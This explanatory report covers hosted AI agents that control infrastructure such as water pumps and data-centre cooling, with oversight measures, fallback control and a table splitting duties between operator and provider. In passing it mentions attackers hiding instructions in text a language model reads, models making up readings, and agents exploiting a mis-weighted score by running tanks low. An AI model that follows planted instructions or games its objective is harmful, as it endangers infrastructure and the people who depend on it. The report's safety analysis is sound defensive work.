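# Hosted autonomous decision agents for critical infrastructure: responsibility and oversight

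## What is a hosted decision agent, and who buys one?

A hosted decision agent is AI software that runs on one company's computers and operates part of another company's physical infrastructure. It chooses and issues commands, such as a new pressure for a water main or a new temperature for a cooling plant, without a person approving each one. The customer pays for it as a continuing service, much like cloud storage.

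Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. Several governments now include data centres, which matters because much of the public evidence on these agents comes from data-centre cooling. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, gives industrial control systems and building management systems as examples.

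Much of this equipment works towards a set point, a target value that a local controller maintains. If the set point for a water main is 4 bar, the controller beside the pump speeds the pump up or slows it down to hold that pressure. A hosted agent typically changes the set point and leaves the controller to reach it.

The provider is the company that runs the agent and sells it as a service. The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure, and its control-room staff watch and run the equipment in real time. Some providers build their agent on a general AI model from another company, the model supplier, so a third business is involved in each decision.

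### Three products that look alike

A hypothetical water company has 40 pumping stations that lift drinking water into storage tanks around a region. Pumping uses a lot of electricity, whose price changes through the day. The company can save money by filling the tanks when power is cheap, but it must keep every tank from running low and avoid putting too much pressure on any pipe.

The company could buy advisory software, which forecasts demand and shows control-room staff a suggested pumping plan. The staff decide whether to follow the plan, and the software itself changes nothing at the stations.

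The company could instead install and run its own automation. The simplest version is a rule that starts a pump when a tank falls below a certain level and stops it when the tank is full. Nobody approves each start either, but the rule sits on the company's own equipment, its engineers can read it, and it stays the same until they change it. The company can also run more sophisticated automation itself, including software that learns.

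In this example, the company instead buys a hosted decision agent. The stations send readings to the provider's computers, and every five minutes the agent sends new pump settings to each of the 40 stations. That is 11,520 station updates a day, far too many for anyone to approve one at a time. The company keeps its old tank-level rules as fallback control, meaning the conventional automation or manual operation that takes over when somebody stops the agent or the connection fails.

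Product labels are a poor guide to which of these a vendor is selling. FLUIX AI (2026) announced the results of an "autonomous" cooling deployment at the TenHats data centre, and in the same release described its method as human-in-the-loop control within operator-approved limits. "Human-in-the-loop" can mean that staff approve each change, or only that they set the limits beforehand. In water, the International Water Association's *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (2025) defines agentic AI as systems that can act and decide "without human intervention". The software vendor Xylem Vue uses the term more loosely. Its agents are "autonomous coordinators", according to Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations* (2026), but customers start with advisory systems, choose which critical decisions need human validation, and automate more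 as their trust grows.

A buyer can tell what kind of product is on offer, whatever its label, by asking whether anything in the plant changes if the staff do nothing, and whose computers make the decision.

### Optimisers, learners and language models

Most agents that move equipment use one of two related methods. An optimisation program uses a mathematical model of the network to search for the cheapest set of actions that keeps every pressure and level within bounds. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, often in a simulator first, receives a score for each result, and shifts towards actions that score well. *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* explains that, for cooling, the score balances energy savings against thermal performance. Both methods produce numbers that a controller can use directly.

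A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text in response to a prompt. An agent built on one can read an alarm log or a written request, work out a series of steps and call other software to carry them out.

An optimiser or a learned controller can fail when the plant stops resembling the one it was built for, because of a replaced pump, a faulty sensor or an unusually dry summer. CISA uses the term "model drift" for the loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data. The agent keeps issuing precise numbers, but they suit the plant as it was before the change. The score the agent optimises can also be wrong from the start. For example, an agent with a reward for cheap pumping and too small a penalty for low tanks will learn to run the tanks low.

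A language model can make up a plausible but false reading or reason. It may also give different answers to the same question, because its engineers usually build in some randomness. An attacker can try to steer it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Bounds on the set points will stop an absurd value from either sort of agent, but they won't catch a made-up justification for a value within them. CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

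According to CISA, predictive machine learning is used in the layers from field sensors up to site-wide supervision, while language models are typically used in the business network above. But a provider can combine the two by putting a language model in front of an optimiser, so that staff type a request in ordinary words and the optimiser does the calculations.

### What is in use

Data-centre cooling has the longest public record, and it shows why operators move from taking software's advice to letting it act. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. Cooling Post reports that staff learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how Google then let the software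 act. The software sends commands back to the data centre, where the local control system verifies them before implementing them, and staff can leave AI control at any time. Technically, this resembles a hosted agent, but Google was both supplier and customer. Meta has also worked on its own system, and its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) concentrates on the set point for airflow.

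Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, is closer to an ordinary customer. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026), an engineering director there, describes a reinforcement-learning model that makes small changes to temperature and humidity "without the need for direct human intervention". Each change passes through a gateway that blocks anything outside safe operating ranges. The cooling software at the Frankfurt site came from an outside firm, Etalytics, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Equinix uses AI to increase energy efficiency at Frankfurt DC by 9%*. So by the operator's own account, this is an agent that acts, and it has a separate supplier. Benitez does not say where the model runs, so the hosting is unconfirmed. He reserves the word "agentic" for something more ambitious, which he says very few companies are doing with physical systems.

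*Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) names Vigilent and Phaidra alongside Etalytics as examples of vendors whose software sets equipment parameters automatically. Vigilent has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage. Phaidra lists CoreWeave, Nvidia and AirTrunk among the companies that have deployed its agents, but the list doesn't show how much freedom each customer gives the agents.

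Vendors are keener on AI than their customers. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data-centre suppliers said they now offer AI features, most often for cooling and energy management. Another 38% had no such features and no plans for any, and gave low customer demand as one of the main reasons. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked 613 respondents at data-centre owners and operators what they would let an adequately trained AI do. While 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, only 31% would let it change settings such as cooling set points within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. These answers measure willingness and are little guide to how many sites have such control running. Public case studies are scarce, partly because the companies with experience do not want to help their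 competitors.

The clearest industrial case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents from the automation company Yokogawa directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. According to the companies' account, which Grant relays in *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, checked their reliability and then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the existing safety functions still applied. Yokogawa (2025) calls this autonomous control AI, and the label seems fair because the agents act. But nothing in the account suggests that they run on Yokogawa's premises. Fadhili looks like plant automation that includes learning. It is good evidence that such agents can run a hazardous process, but not that anyone should run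 such a process from off site.

In water, the products most similar to the invented company's are fairly old. Global Infrastructure Hub describes i2O, which optimises pressure at critical points in Cape Town's network, and R-TAP, which several Philippine water districts use to manage pressure by controlling pumps. Both appear to act on the network, though it is less clear where the software runs. More recent contracts often cover only advice. Southern Water, which has 3,476 wastewater pumping stations in the south of England, has a six-year, £7 million agreement with the firm Samotics, according to the newsletter Inside AquAI. Samotics monitors the pumps and sends alerts to people, who decide how to respond. Even a vendor's AI product manager, David Torres of Xylem Vue, told Water Today that "not all decisions should be automated and fully delegated to these systems".

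Large headline counts warrant caution for the same reason. Alexander and Edwards (2026) cite 107 utility-led AI initiatives in *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard*. Alexander works for Xylem, which sells such systems, and an "AI initiative" doesn't necessarily control anything.

Much of the "agentic" software now sold to utilities still only gives advice or does office work, and the clearest examples are at electricity companies. In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI. Most of the uses in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* are far from live control. Consolidated Edison uses AI in customer service and inspection, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities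 mainly use AI for forecasting and setting maintenance priorities, and that the difficulty of auditing it is holding back wider use. POWER Magazine adds chatbots and billing. Public money is going into real-time grid tools, for example through the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, but Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes their purpose as supporting the people who operate the grid.

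Grid batteries are an exception. Their owners earn money by charging and discharging as prices change, which happens too quickly for a person to weigh every trade. Tesla's cloud-based Autobidder places a battery's market bids automatically. Mobile networks have also had software for more than a decade that adjusts antenna tilt, or the point at which a phone switches masts, without an engineer approving each change. The network operator usually runs that software itself, so most of it counts as in-house automation.

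### Why operators buy, and what they give up

The shortage of qualified staff is probably the strongest reason to buy. More than half of the respondents to Donnellan and colleagues' survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates. According to the Asian Development Bank's *How to Increase Water Supply Efficiency with Artificial Intelligence*, many water utilities, particularly in developing countries, lack the capacity to use large data sets in daily operations. A regional water company is unlikely to hire a reinforcement-learning team for 40 pumping stations. A provider can spread the cost of such a team over many customers, and the same team can retrain the model as pumps and demand change. Google and Meta built their own systems, but they already employed people with the necessary skills.

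Advisory software does not solve the staffing problem, because somebody still has to read the advice. Benitez says workers have no time to look at dashboards. Smolaks accepts that advice cannot match the efficiency gains of full automation, but sees it as a way for operators to build confidence first.

Computing power is a weaker reason to choose hosting than sales material might suggest. Smolaks notes that most AI applications for managing data centres need only a server or two. A water company could house that in a cupboard, but it would lack someone to look after the model. Hosting is therefore more often a commercial choice than a technical necessity. CISA tells operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises or without a constant connection to the vendor.

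In exchange, the operator gives up some control over how its equipment behaves and some ability to see why. Smolaks lists loss of control, poor visibility of the reasoning and unclear accountability among the common objections. The operator also sends its data off site. CISA warns that pressures and flow rates can expose an organisation's patterns of activity, and that a foreign provider may have to obey its own government against the customer's interests. In the same guidance, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, so a company that buys a hosted agent needs a good answer to that advice.

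Staff lose their skills more slowly. CISA expects heavy reliance on AI to erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails, and Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a similar concern about data centres. At the water company, the people who used to plan each night's pumping by hand may not have done it for a year when the agent first stops responding.

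## How does a remote agent control physical equipment?

Every five minutes, the water company sends readings to the company that hosts its agent, and the agent sends back pump settings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop in unusual detail. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems, used a learning agent to control the cooling plant at two commercial sites, also on a five-minute cycle. Many of the difficulties they met would arise at a pumping station too.

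### One decision cycle

The cycle begins with sensors on the operator's equipment, which measure tank levels, flows and pressures. A gateway at the edge of the operator's network sends the readings to the provider. Readings can be wrong before they are sent. Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one number, and sensors whose units did not match the limits written for them. A stuck sensor is particularly hard to spot because its number looks reasonable. If a tank gauge freezes at 3 metres, the agent may go on drawing water long after the real level has dropped. Timestamps catch readings that arrive late, but a frozen gauge can keep sending an old level with a new timestamp.

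The cooling agent's software filled small gaps in the readings with recent values, up to a set age. Someone has to choose that age limit for each sensor, because a 15-minute-old outdoor temperature is probably harmless, but a small tank can lose a lot of water in 15 minutes. An attacker who can alter the readings can cause harm without breaking into the agent. For example, if full tanks appear empty, an agent that is working correctly will overfill them.

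The next step happens on the provider's computers. In each cycle, the cooling agent compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and the values of 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. When the networks disagreed, the software treated the prediction as less certain and left a wider margin. For an upper limit, the software accepted a combination only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how far they differ) and u is the limit. If the water company's agent worked in the same way and a pipe had a limit of 6 bar, an average predicted pressure of 5.6 bar would pass with a σ of 0.3 and fail with a σ of 0.5.

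The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. But 5% of the time it explored, choosing a promising combination with a less certain prediction to learn from the result. An operator should ask a provider whether its agent does this on live equipment. The calculation had to finish within a minute, while the readings were still current. Model drift causes harm at this step because the predictions describe the plant as it was before it changed.

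Before sending a command, the provider's software checks it against limits agreed with the operator. The software can easily guarantee limits on the command itself. If no pump may run above 90% of full speed, it discards any command for a higher speed. Limits on the result are harder to guarantee because the software can only predict what will happen. Whether a tank stays above 2 metres, for example, depends on how much water customers use in the next hour. Luo and colleagues guaranteed their 59 limits on commands and accepted occasional breaches of their 24 limits on results. The building managers had never had to write their limits down so exactly, and some of the limits conflicted, which left the agent with no permissible action in some cycles.

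The command then travels back over a network that may belong to neither company. It can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, and an attacker can try to alter it or replay an old one. A digital signature exposes any alteration. A sequence number and an expiry time let the company's gateway refuse a setting that made sense at 02:00 but arrives at 02:20. CISA warns that cloud connections add delay. Two seconds is trivial for a pump setting that lasts five minutes but too long for a valve that must react to a pressure surge, so fast control stays on site.

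At the station, the operator's own control system checks the command again and the local controller carries it out. In the cooling trials, the building's control system could alter an unsafe command before passing it on. This protects the plant, but the provider needs to know about the change. If the agent requests 80% speed and the station limits it to 70%, a model that learns from the requested speed will predict the pump's behaviour incorrectly. On-site software updates cause a similar problem. During the trials, engineers changed the software that interpreted the agent's commands several times.

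Both companies then record the cycle. CISA advises operators to keep timestamped logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, and to give the AI an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If the two companies' clocks differ by a few minutes, their logs may conflict on whether a command came before or after a pipe burst.

### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres were running a loop like this in 2018. According to DeepMind, the agent ran in the cloud and took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software dropped low-confidence actions and checked the rest against safety constraints set by data-centre staff. The site then checked incoming commands against a separate set of constraints. This second check still works if the list in the cloud is out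 of date or the cloud software has a fault.

DeepMind lists eight safety mechanisms. Besides the confidence estimates and the double check, the system had constant communication between cloud and site, and continuous monitoring for breaches of the constraints. A breach automatically switched the system to a neutral state, with a gradual handover so that the equipment did not change settings abruptly. The site's conventional rules were the backup, and a human command overrode any action by the AI.

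When the agent first took control, the sites used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. DeepMind had deliberately kept the agent within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the agent with past performance instead of with a conventional controller working under the same conditions, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes at the sites. The figures also cover only cooling, which is one part of a data centre's electricity use.

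This system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed because no public primary source rules out predictive control, in which software forecasts the effect of each option and picks the best. However, Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning method as similar to Google's. Whether the agent experiments on the plant matters more to an operator than what kind of AI it is.

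### Trials in commercial buildings

Data centres need a fairly steady amount of cooling. Luo and colleagues' two sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These were harder to control because demand for cooling changed with the number of people inside.

Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and Trane's conventional controller running the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This design is much stronger than Google's before-and-after comparison. Engineers had also tuned the conventional controller, so the agent was compared with a better system than many buildings have. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within its limits about as often as the conventional controller.

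The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the agent had fewer options. The *Survey* rightly treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, since three months is too short to show how an agent performs over a whole year.

The researchers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from the conventional controller. Because that controller followed fixed rules, many settings never changed, so the records held little evidence of what other settings would do. Early models often predicted well from weather and load without using the settings they were built to choose. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this fault. The researchers caught it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The water company could have the same problem. If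 staff followed the same plan every night, even ten years of pump records would contain few examples of anything else.

The chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a mistake about how many to run could not be corrected quickly. The team therefore wrote conventional rules for this important decision and left the model to choose the other settings.

### A chemical plant, and what has followed

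Yokogawa's agent at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has a much longer record. The plant belonged to JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. In one of its distillation columns, staff had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not achieved both.

According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies trained the agent on a simulator, tested it against past and live data, and checked that experienced staff were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, staff reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The agent then controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. Staff never took over manually during that time, and every batch met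 its specification.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable control. The same model kept working after engineers modified the plant and as the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. It used 40% less steam than manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. By 2026 the agent had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

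Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. Even so, a customer keeping an agent in production for four years is evidence that a three-month trial cannot provide. The 40% saving is not comparable with those in the cooling trials because it covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in one column and is measured against people adjusting valves by hand.

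The design also differs from a hosted service. The agent worked through the plant's existing control system, and the commercial service that Yokogawa launched in 2023 runs on edge controllers, industrial computers close to the equipment. Keeping this agent nearby makes good engineering sense because it moved the valves directly instead of giving a local controller a set point to hold. If the link to such an agent fails, the valves stay where they were while conditions in the column change.

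In 2025 Yokogawa extended the same method to Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. These figures are early, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes the detailed evaluation as still under way.

The best public evidence for remote control comes from cooling, where temperatures usually change slowly enough for the system to tolerate a missed message. The hazardous plants with published results have kept the agent closely tied to their own control systems. Even for cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that deployment evidence "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication", and that researchers who report accurate predictions rarely show how much energy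 those predictions saved.

### Limits, timers and fallback

CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. The basic protections therefore have to work without human intervention.

Action limits are bounds on what the agent may do, enforced by something other than the agent. In one of the cooling trials, the chillers' set points had to stay between 40°F and 52°F (about 4°C to 11°C). The agent's own software applied that range, which is useful but not enough, because a fault in the software could also disable the limit. At the water company, each station's controller should store its own copy of the limits and reject any setting outside them, whoever sent it.

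Limits on individual stations do not protect the network as a whole. Forty pumps can all run at permitted speeds and still put too much pressure on a pipe they share, so the company also needs limits on combined flow and pressure, checked at a point that receives data from all the stations.

Rate limits restrict how quickly a setting may change. If a pump's speed may move by no more than 10 percentage points per cycle, a faulty agent needs five cycles, or 25 minutes, to push it from 40% to 90%. This reduces the shock to the pipes and gives alarms time to sound. But a burst main may require a sudden change, so an emergency stop has to bypass the rate limit.

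An on-site watchdog timer detects when the agent's commands stop arriving. It counts down and restarts each time a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the local controller stops relying on the agent and switches to fallback control. If commands are due every five minutes, a 12-minute timer tolerates one missed command and trips after two in a row. The timer should restart only when the agent sends a fresh, valid decision. A signal that the provider's server is on is not enough, because the server can keep sending it after the agent has crashed. The timer does not protect against bad commands that arrive on time.

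Some controllers hold the last setting when commands stop. This may be fine for a pressure target, but a controller that keeps following an instruction to fill a tank will eventually overflow it. Fallback control has to respond to conditions at the station, as the company's old tank-level rules do.

Those rules may still take over at a bad time. Suppose the agent has let every tank run low because power will be cheap at noon, and the connection fails at 11:30. The rules could start pumps at all 40 stations almost at once, causing a jump in pressure and electricity demand. To avoid this, the company can stagger the restarts and set a minimum tank level that leaves the fallback rules enough water to work with. The higher minimum reduces the savings somewhat, much as Google's narrower operating range did.

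In the cooling trials, the conventional controller ran the plant by default. The agent took over only after the operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either side could disable the agent by hand, and then only Trane could switch it on again. It makes sense for stopping an agent to be easier than restarting it, because the fault that stopped it may still be there.

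Beneath these controls, the equipment should have a safety system that the agent cannot influence, with its own sensors, logic and means of shutdown. At a pumping station, this could be a pressure switch that cuts power to the pump regardless of the controller's commands. Sakura told the conference that at Yokkaichi "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms, interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment all stayed in place.

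The system must be able to overrule the agent because an optimiser tends to work close to its limits, where the savings are, and because its model of the plant may be wrong. Luo and colleagues give an example of both problems. The supply water in one plant had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and the agent learned to allow for this. It set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. That was correct as long as the main sensor was accurate. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could have produced water at 47°F until the model adjusted. Slightly warm cooling water does little harm, but a similar error in a water main could burst a pipe, and a safety switch that relied on the same faulty sensor would not trip.

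### The return path

The joint guidance that CISA published in December 2025 favors designs in which the operator pushes data out of the OT network and no outside system has persistent access to it. This works well for advisory software, such as the guidance's own monitoring example, a maintenance predictor that can only read data. A hosted agent also has to send commands into the network. CISA accepts that some AI will control equipment directly and recommends safety thresholds for it, but its advice on network design is mostly about getting data out safely.

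In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, again with CISA and other agencies, published more detailed advice in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. It advises operators to open every connection from inside the OT network and to make traffic one-way and outbound where possible. It also recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over OT equipment.

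A hosted agent can follow part of this advice, because data can flow both ways over a connection regardless of which side opens it. Every five minutes, the water company's gateway can contact an intermediary server, called a broker, in a buffer zone between the OT network and the outside world. The gateway uploads the latest readings, collects any new settings the provider has left there, and closes the connection. Nobody outside can open a connection into the OT network, so there is no open port for an attacker to find.

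The gateway can also reject any message that doesn't match an expected structure and range of values, as NCSC recommends. The water company's messages are simple enough to check strictly. Each must contain a known station, a number within its permitted range, a recent time and a valid signature. Free text from a language model would be much harder to check, which is a good reason to keep it out of the command path.

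None of this removes the return path. A gateway that collects commands every five minutes gives the provider continuing influence over the pumps, even if each connection lasts only a second. An attacker who takes over the provider's systems can send well-formed, correctly signed commands through the approved route. The company then depends on its action limits and its independent safety system.

A data diode is a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. A station with a diode on its only link could send readings to the provider but could not receive commands. A second diode pointing the other way would let commands in, but NCSC calls a pair of diodes with ordinary software handling the incoming data an "anti-pattern", meaning a common design to avoid. For two-way traffic, it suggests cross-domain solutions, which combine several security controls and check the structure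 of incoming data in hardware. A regional water company may not want to buy and maintain these for 40 stations.

On a strict reading, then, a hosted decision agent goes against the agencies' advice. An operator could argue that the agent is a control system rather than an analytics tool, but the provider's computers would then need the same protection as a control system. Neither document is binding, and NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. NCSC does ask operators to document the business case for each connection, name a senior person who owns the risk, and consider whether the new dependency would make the site harder to isolate in an emergency.

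The operator can avoid much of the conflict by running the agent on site, as Yokogawa's edge service does, while the provider supplies the model and its updates. Commands then never cross the boundary, and updates cross it rarely enough for staff to test each one before installing it. The operator would have to maintain more equipment, though, which is part of what it hoped to avoid by buying a hosted service.

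If the utility keeps the hosted version, it needs a tested way to cut the provider off without shutting down everything else. NCSC suggests that a site with a diode on its outgoing data could keep that link running while it isolates the rest. The provider would still receive readings from all 40 stations and could telephone the control room with advice, but the old tank-level rules would control the pumps. Losing the service for months is a separate problem.

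## Which tasks fall to the provider and which to the operator?

A task should go to the company that has both the knowledge and the control to do it, but with a hosted agent these are often split between the operator and the provider. For example, a water company knows that one of its tanks supplies a hospital, but it cannot change how the agent weighs keeping tanks full against pumping when electricity is cheap. The provider can change that weighting in an afternoon but may not know about the hospital.

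Giving every duty to one side does not solve this, because that side becomes liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. In practice, the burden tends to shift to the customer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have in some settings passed risk management on to their users, even where the users had little practical control.

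### From purchase to retirement

The operator has to choose which equipment the agent may run, because the operator knows what happens if a station fails. A station that fills a tank holding twelve hours' supply is a better candidate than one that feeds homes directly. CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. The provider is responsible for disclosing where its agent has performed badly for other customers, which the operator cannot find out alone.

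Smaller operators may struggle even with their own share of the tasks. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with five infrastructure sectors, describes large differences in money and expertise between operators. A company that buys a hosted agent because it has no AI specialists may need to pay an independent engineer to assess the agent.

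The provider and the water company have to set the objectives together. Suppose the water company says that tanks should stay above 2 metres, and the provider turns this into a penalty of £50 for each hour below that level. If delaying the pumps saves £80 of electricity but leaves a tank low for an hour, the agent will delay them, because the saving exceeds the penalty by £30. The water company never said how large the penalty should be, so the provider had to choose a figure. To help the water company's staff spot a badly chosen penalty, the provider can show them what the agent would have done on past days they remember well. Any level that the water company would not let the agent breach to save money should be an action limit instead of a penalty.

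Testing needs both the provider's model and the operator's plant. CISA recommends starting on test equipment, moving to more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then using the live plant. The provider can run these tests, but it should not also choose every case and set the pass mark. The water company can hold back records of its worst days, such as a burst main or a power cut in a heatwave, and test the agent on them. A model supplier's own tests will not replace this work because, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains, some risks appear only when a general model is working inside a particular agent, with particular tools and surroundings.

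The operator controls the gateway between the agent and the pumps, so it should issue the provider's credentials and cancel them when they are no longer needed. Control-room staff can see tanks and pressures, while the provider can see prediction errors and may notice the same fault at several customers. The provider can easily miss physical changes, because a technician who recalibrates a sensor, for example, has no reason to think of telling it. The maintenance procedure needs a step for informing the provider, and the provider has to list the changes it needs to know about.

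In an incident, the operator stops the agent and makes the plant safe, while the provider preserves the agent's records and looks for the fault. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that teams start blaming each other when nobody is responsible for detection, containment and repair. Its example intervention plan reserves emergency shutdown for a security chief or another executive. Whoever is on the night shift at a water company must be able to stop the agent without phoning for permission, though the example plan may suit an office system. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies have listed ten voluntary practices for such incidents. CISA also wants the operator's response plan to cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

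Only the operator can practise running the infrastructure without the agent. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, just 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The water company's tank-level rules would spare its staff much of the manual work, but someone still has to check that the rules suit the current network.

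When the agent is retired, the operator cancels the provider's access and restores the old rules. The provider returns the logs and deletes the operator's data. Deletion may be incomplete because, as CISA notes, readings can persist in statistical form in a model trained on them. The companies should agree at the start whether the provider may keep that model.

### The water company's task table

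In the table below, "shared" marks a task that no company can finish alone. "Often nobody's" marks a task that is easy to leave out because it falls between two companies or has no deadline. This second label is based on judgement rather than survey data. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, warns that shared responsibility can turn into an "accountability vacuum", so the shared rows give each company a separate part of the task.

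| Task | Operator | Provider | Model supplier | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the stations | Decides | Discloses known weaknesses | None | None |
| Set objectives and limits (shared) | States priorities, owns the action limits | Writes the scores, shows their effects | None | None |
| Test before use (shared) | Supplies hard cases, sets the pass mark | Runs the tests, hands over all results | Tests the general model, publishes its weaknesses | None |
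| Secure the connection (shared) | Runs the gateway, controls credentials | Signs commands, protects the agent | Protects the general model | Protects buildings and machines |
| Watch daily running (shared) | Watches the water network | Watches the agent's errors | Reports model faults | Reports outages |
| Report changes to pumps and sensors (often nobody's) | Tells the provider | Lists relevant changes, retests | None | None |
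| Update the agent (shared) | Accepts or refuses | Gives notice, tests, keeps the old version | Gives notice of new versions and withdrawals | Gives notice of disruptive changes |
| Retest after the supplier changes its model (often nobody's) | Approves the return to service | Tests the whole agent again | Documents the change | None |
| Respond to an incident (shared) | Stops the agent, makes the plant safe | Preserves records, finds the fault | Helps trace model faults | Preserves server logs |
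| Practise without the agent (often nobody's) | Runs the drills | Takes part in planned shutdowns | None | None |
| Retire the service (often nobody's) | Cancels access, checks the old rules | Returns logs, deletes data | Deletes any data it holds | Deletes stored copies |

The water company has a contract with the provider but probably not with the model supplier or the cloud host. Only the provider's contracts with those companies will bind them to the duties in the last two columns, so the water company should ask to see the relevant terms.

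The operator also needs to name the people on its own side who are responsible for the agent. One participant in Crichton and colleagues' workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model suppliers to separate four jobs internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers that split in detail. A small water company won't have four people to spare, but it can at least make sure that the manager who gains from the energy savings isn't the only one judging whether the agent is safe.

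### Why the cloud industry's model fits poorly

Cloud companies usually divide duties with customers according to the layers of a computer system. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud business looks after the buildings, the machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer looks after its operating system, applications and firewall settings. The provider takes on more of these duties when the customer buys a more complete service.

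This division works well enough for the cloud host in the table. If the water company wrote its own pumping program, ran it on AWS and overfilled a tank, the program would be the company's responsibility. With a hosted agent, the provider's software makes the operator's decisions, so the causes of a bad decision can lie with both the provider and the operator.

Suppose a pipe bursts at 5.8 bar after a command from the agent. The water company had set the agent's limit at 6 bar, which was right when the pipe was new, but the pipe has aged and the limit should now be 5.5. The agent had predicted only 5.2 bar because its model underestimated the surge when two pumps start together. Correcting just one of these errors would not have stopped the command, because the predicted 5.2 bar is below the correct limit of 5.5, and the actual 5.8 is below the old limit of 6. Dividing tasks by layers gives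 neither the provider nor the water company the job of checking the limit and the prediction together.

The cloud model is also mainly about security and compliance, but a secure system can still choose the wrong pump setting. In Microsoft's version for AI, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Extending that rule to operating decisions would make the provider responsible for choosing each set point, and the operator responsible for the limits and the condition of the pumps. That is a sensible start, though it doesn't settle the case of the burst pipe.

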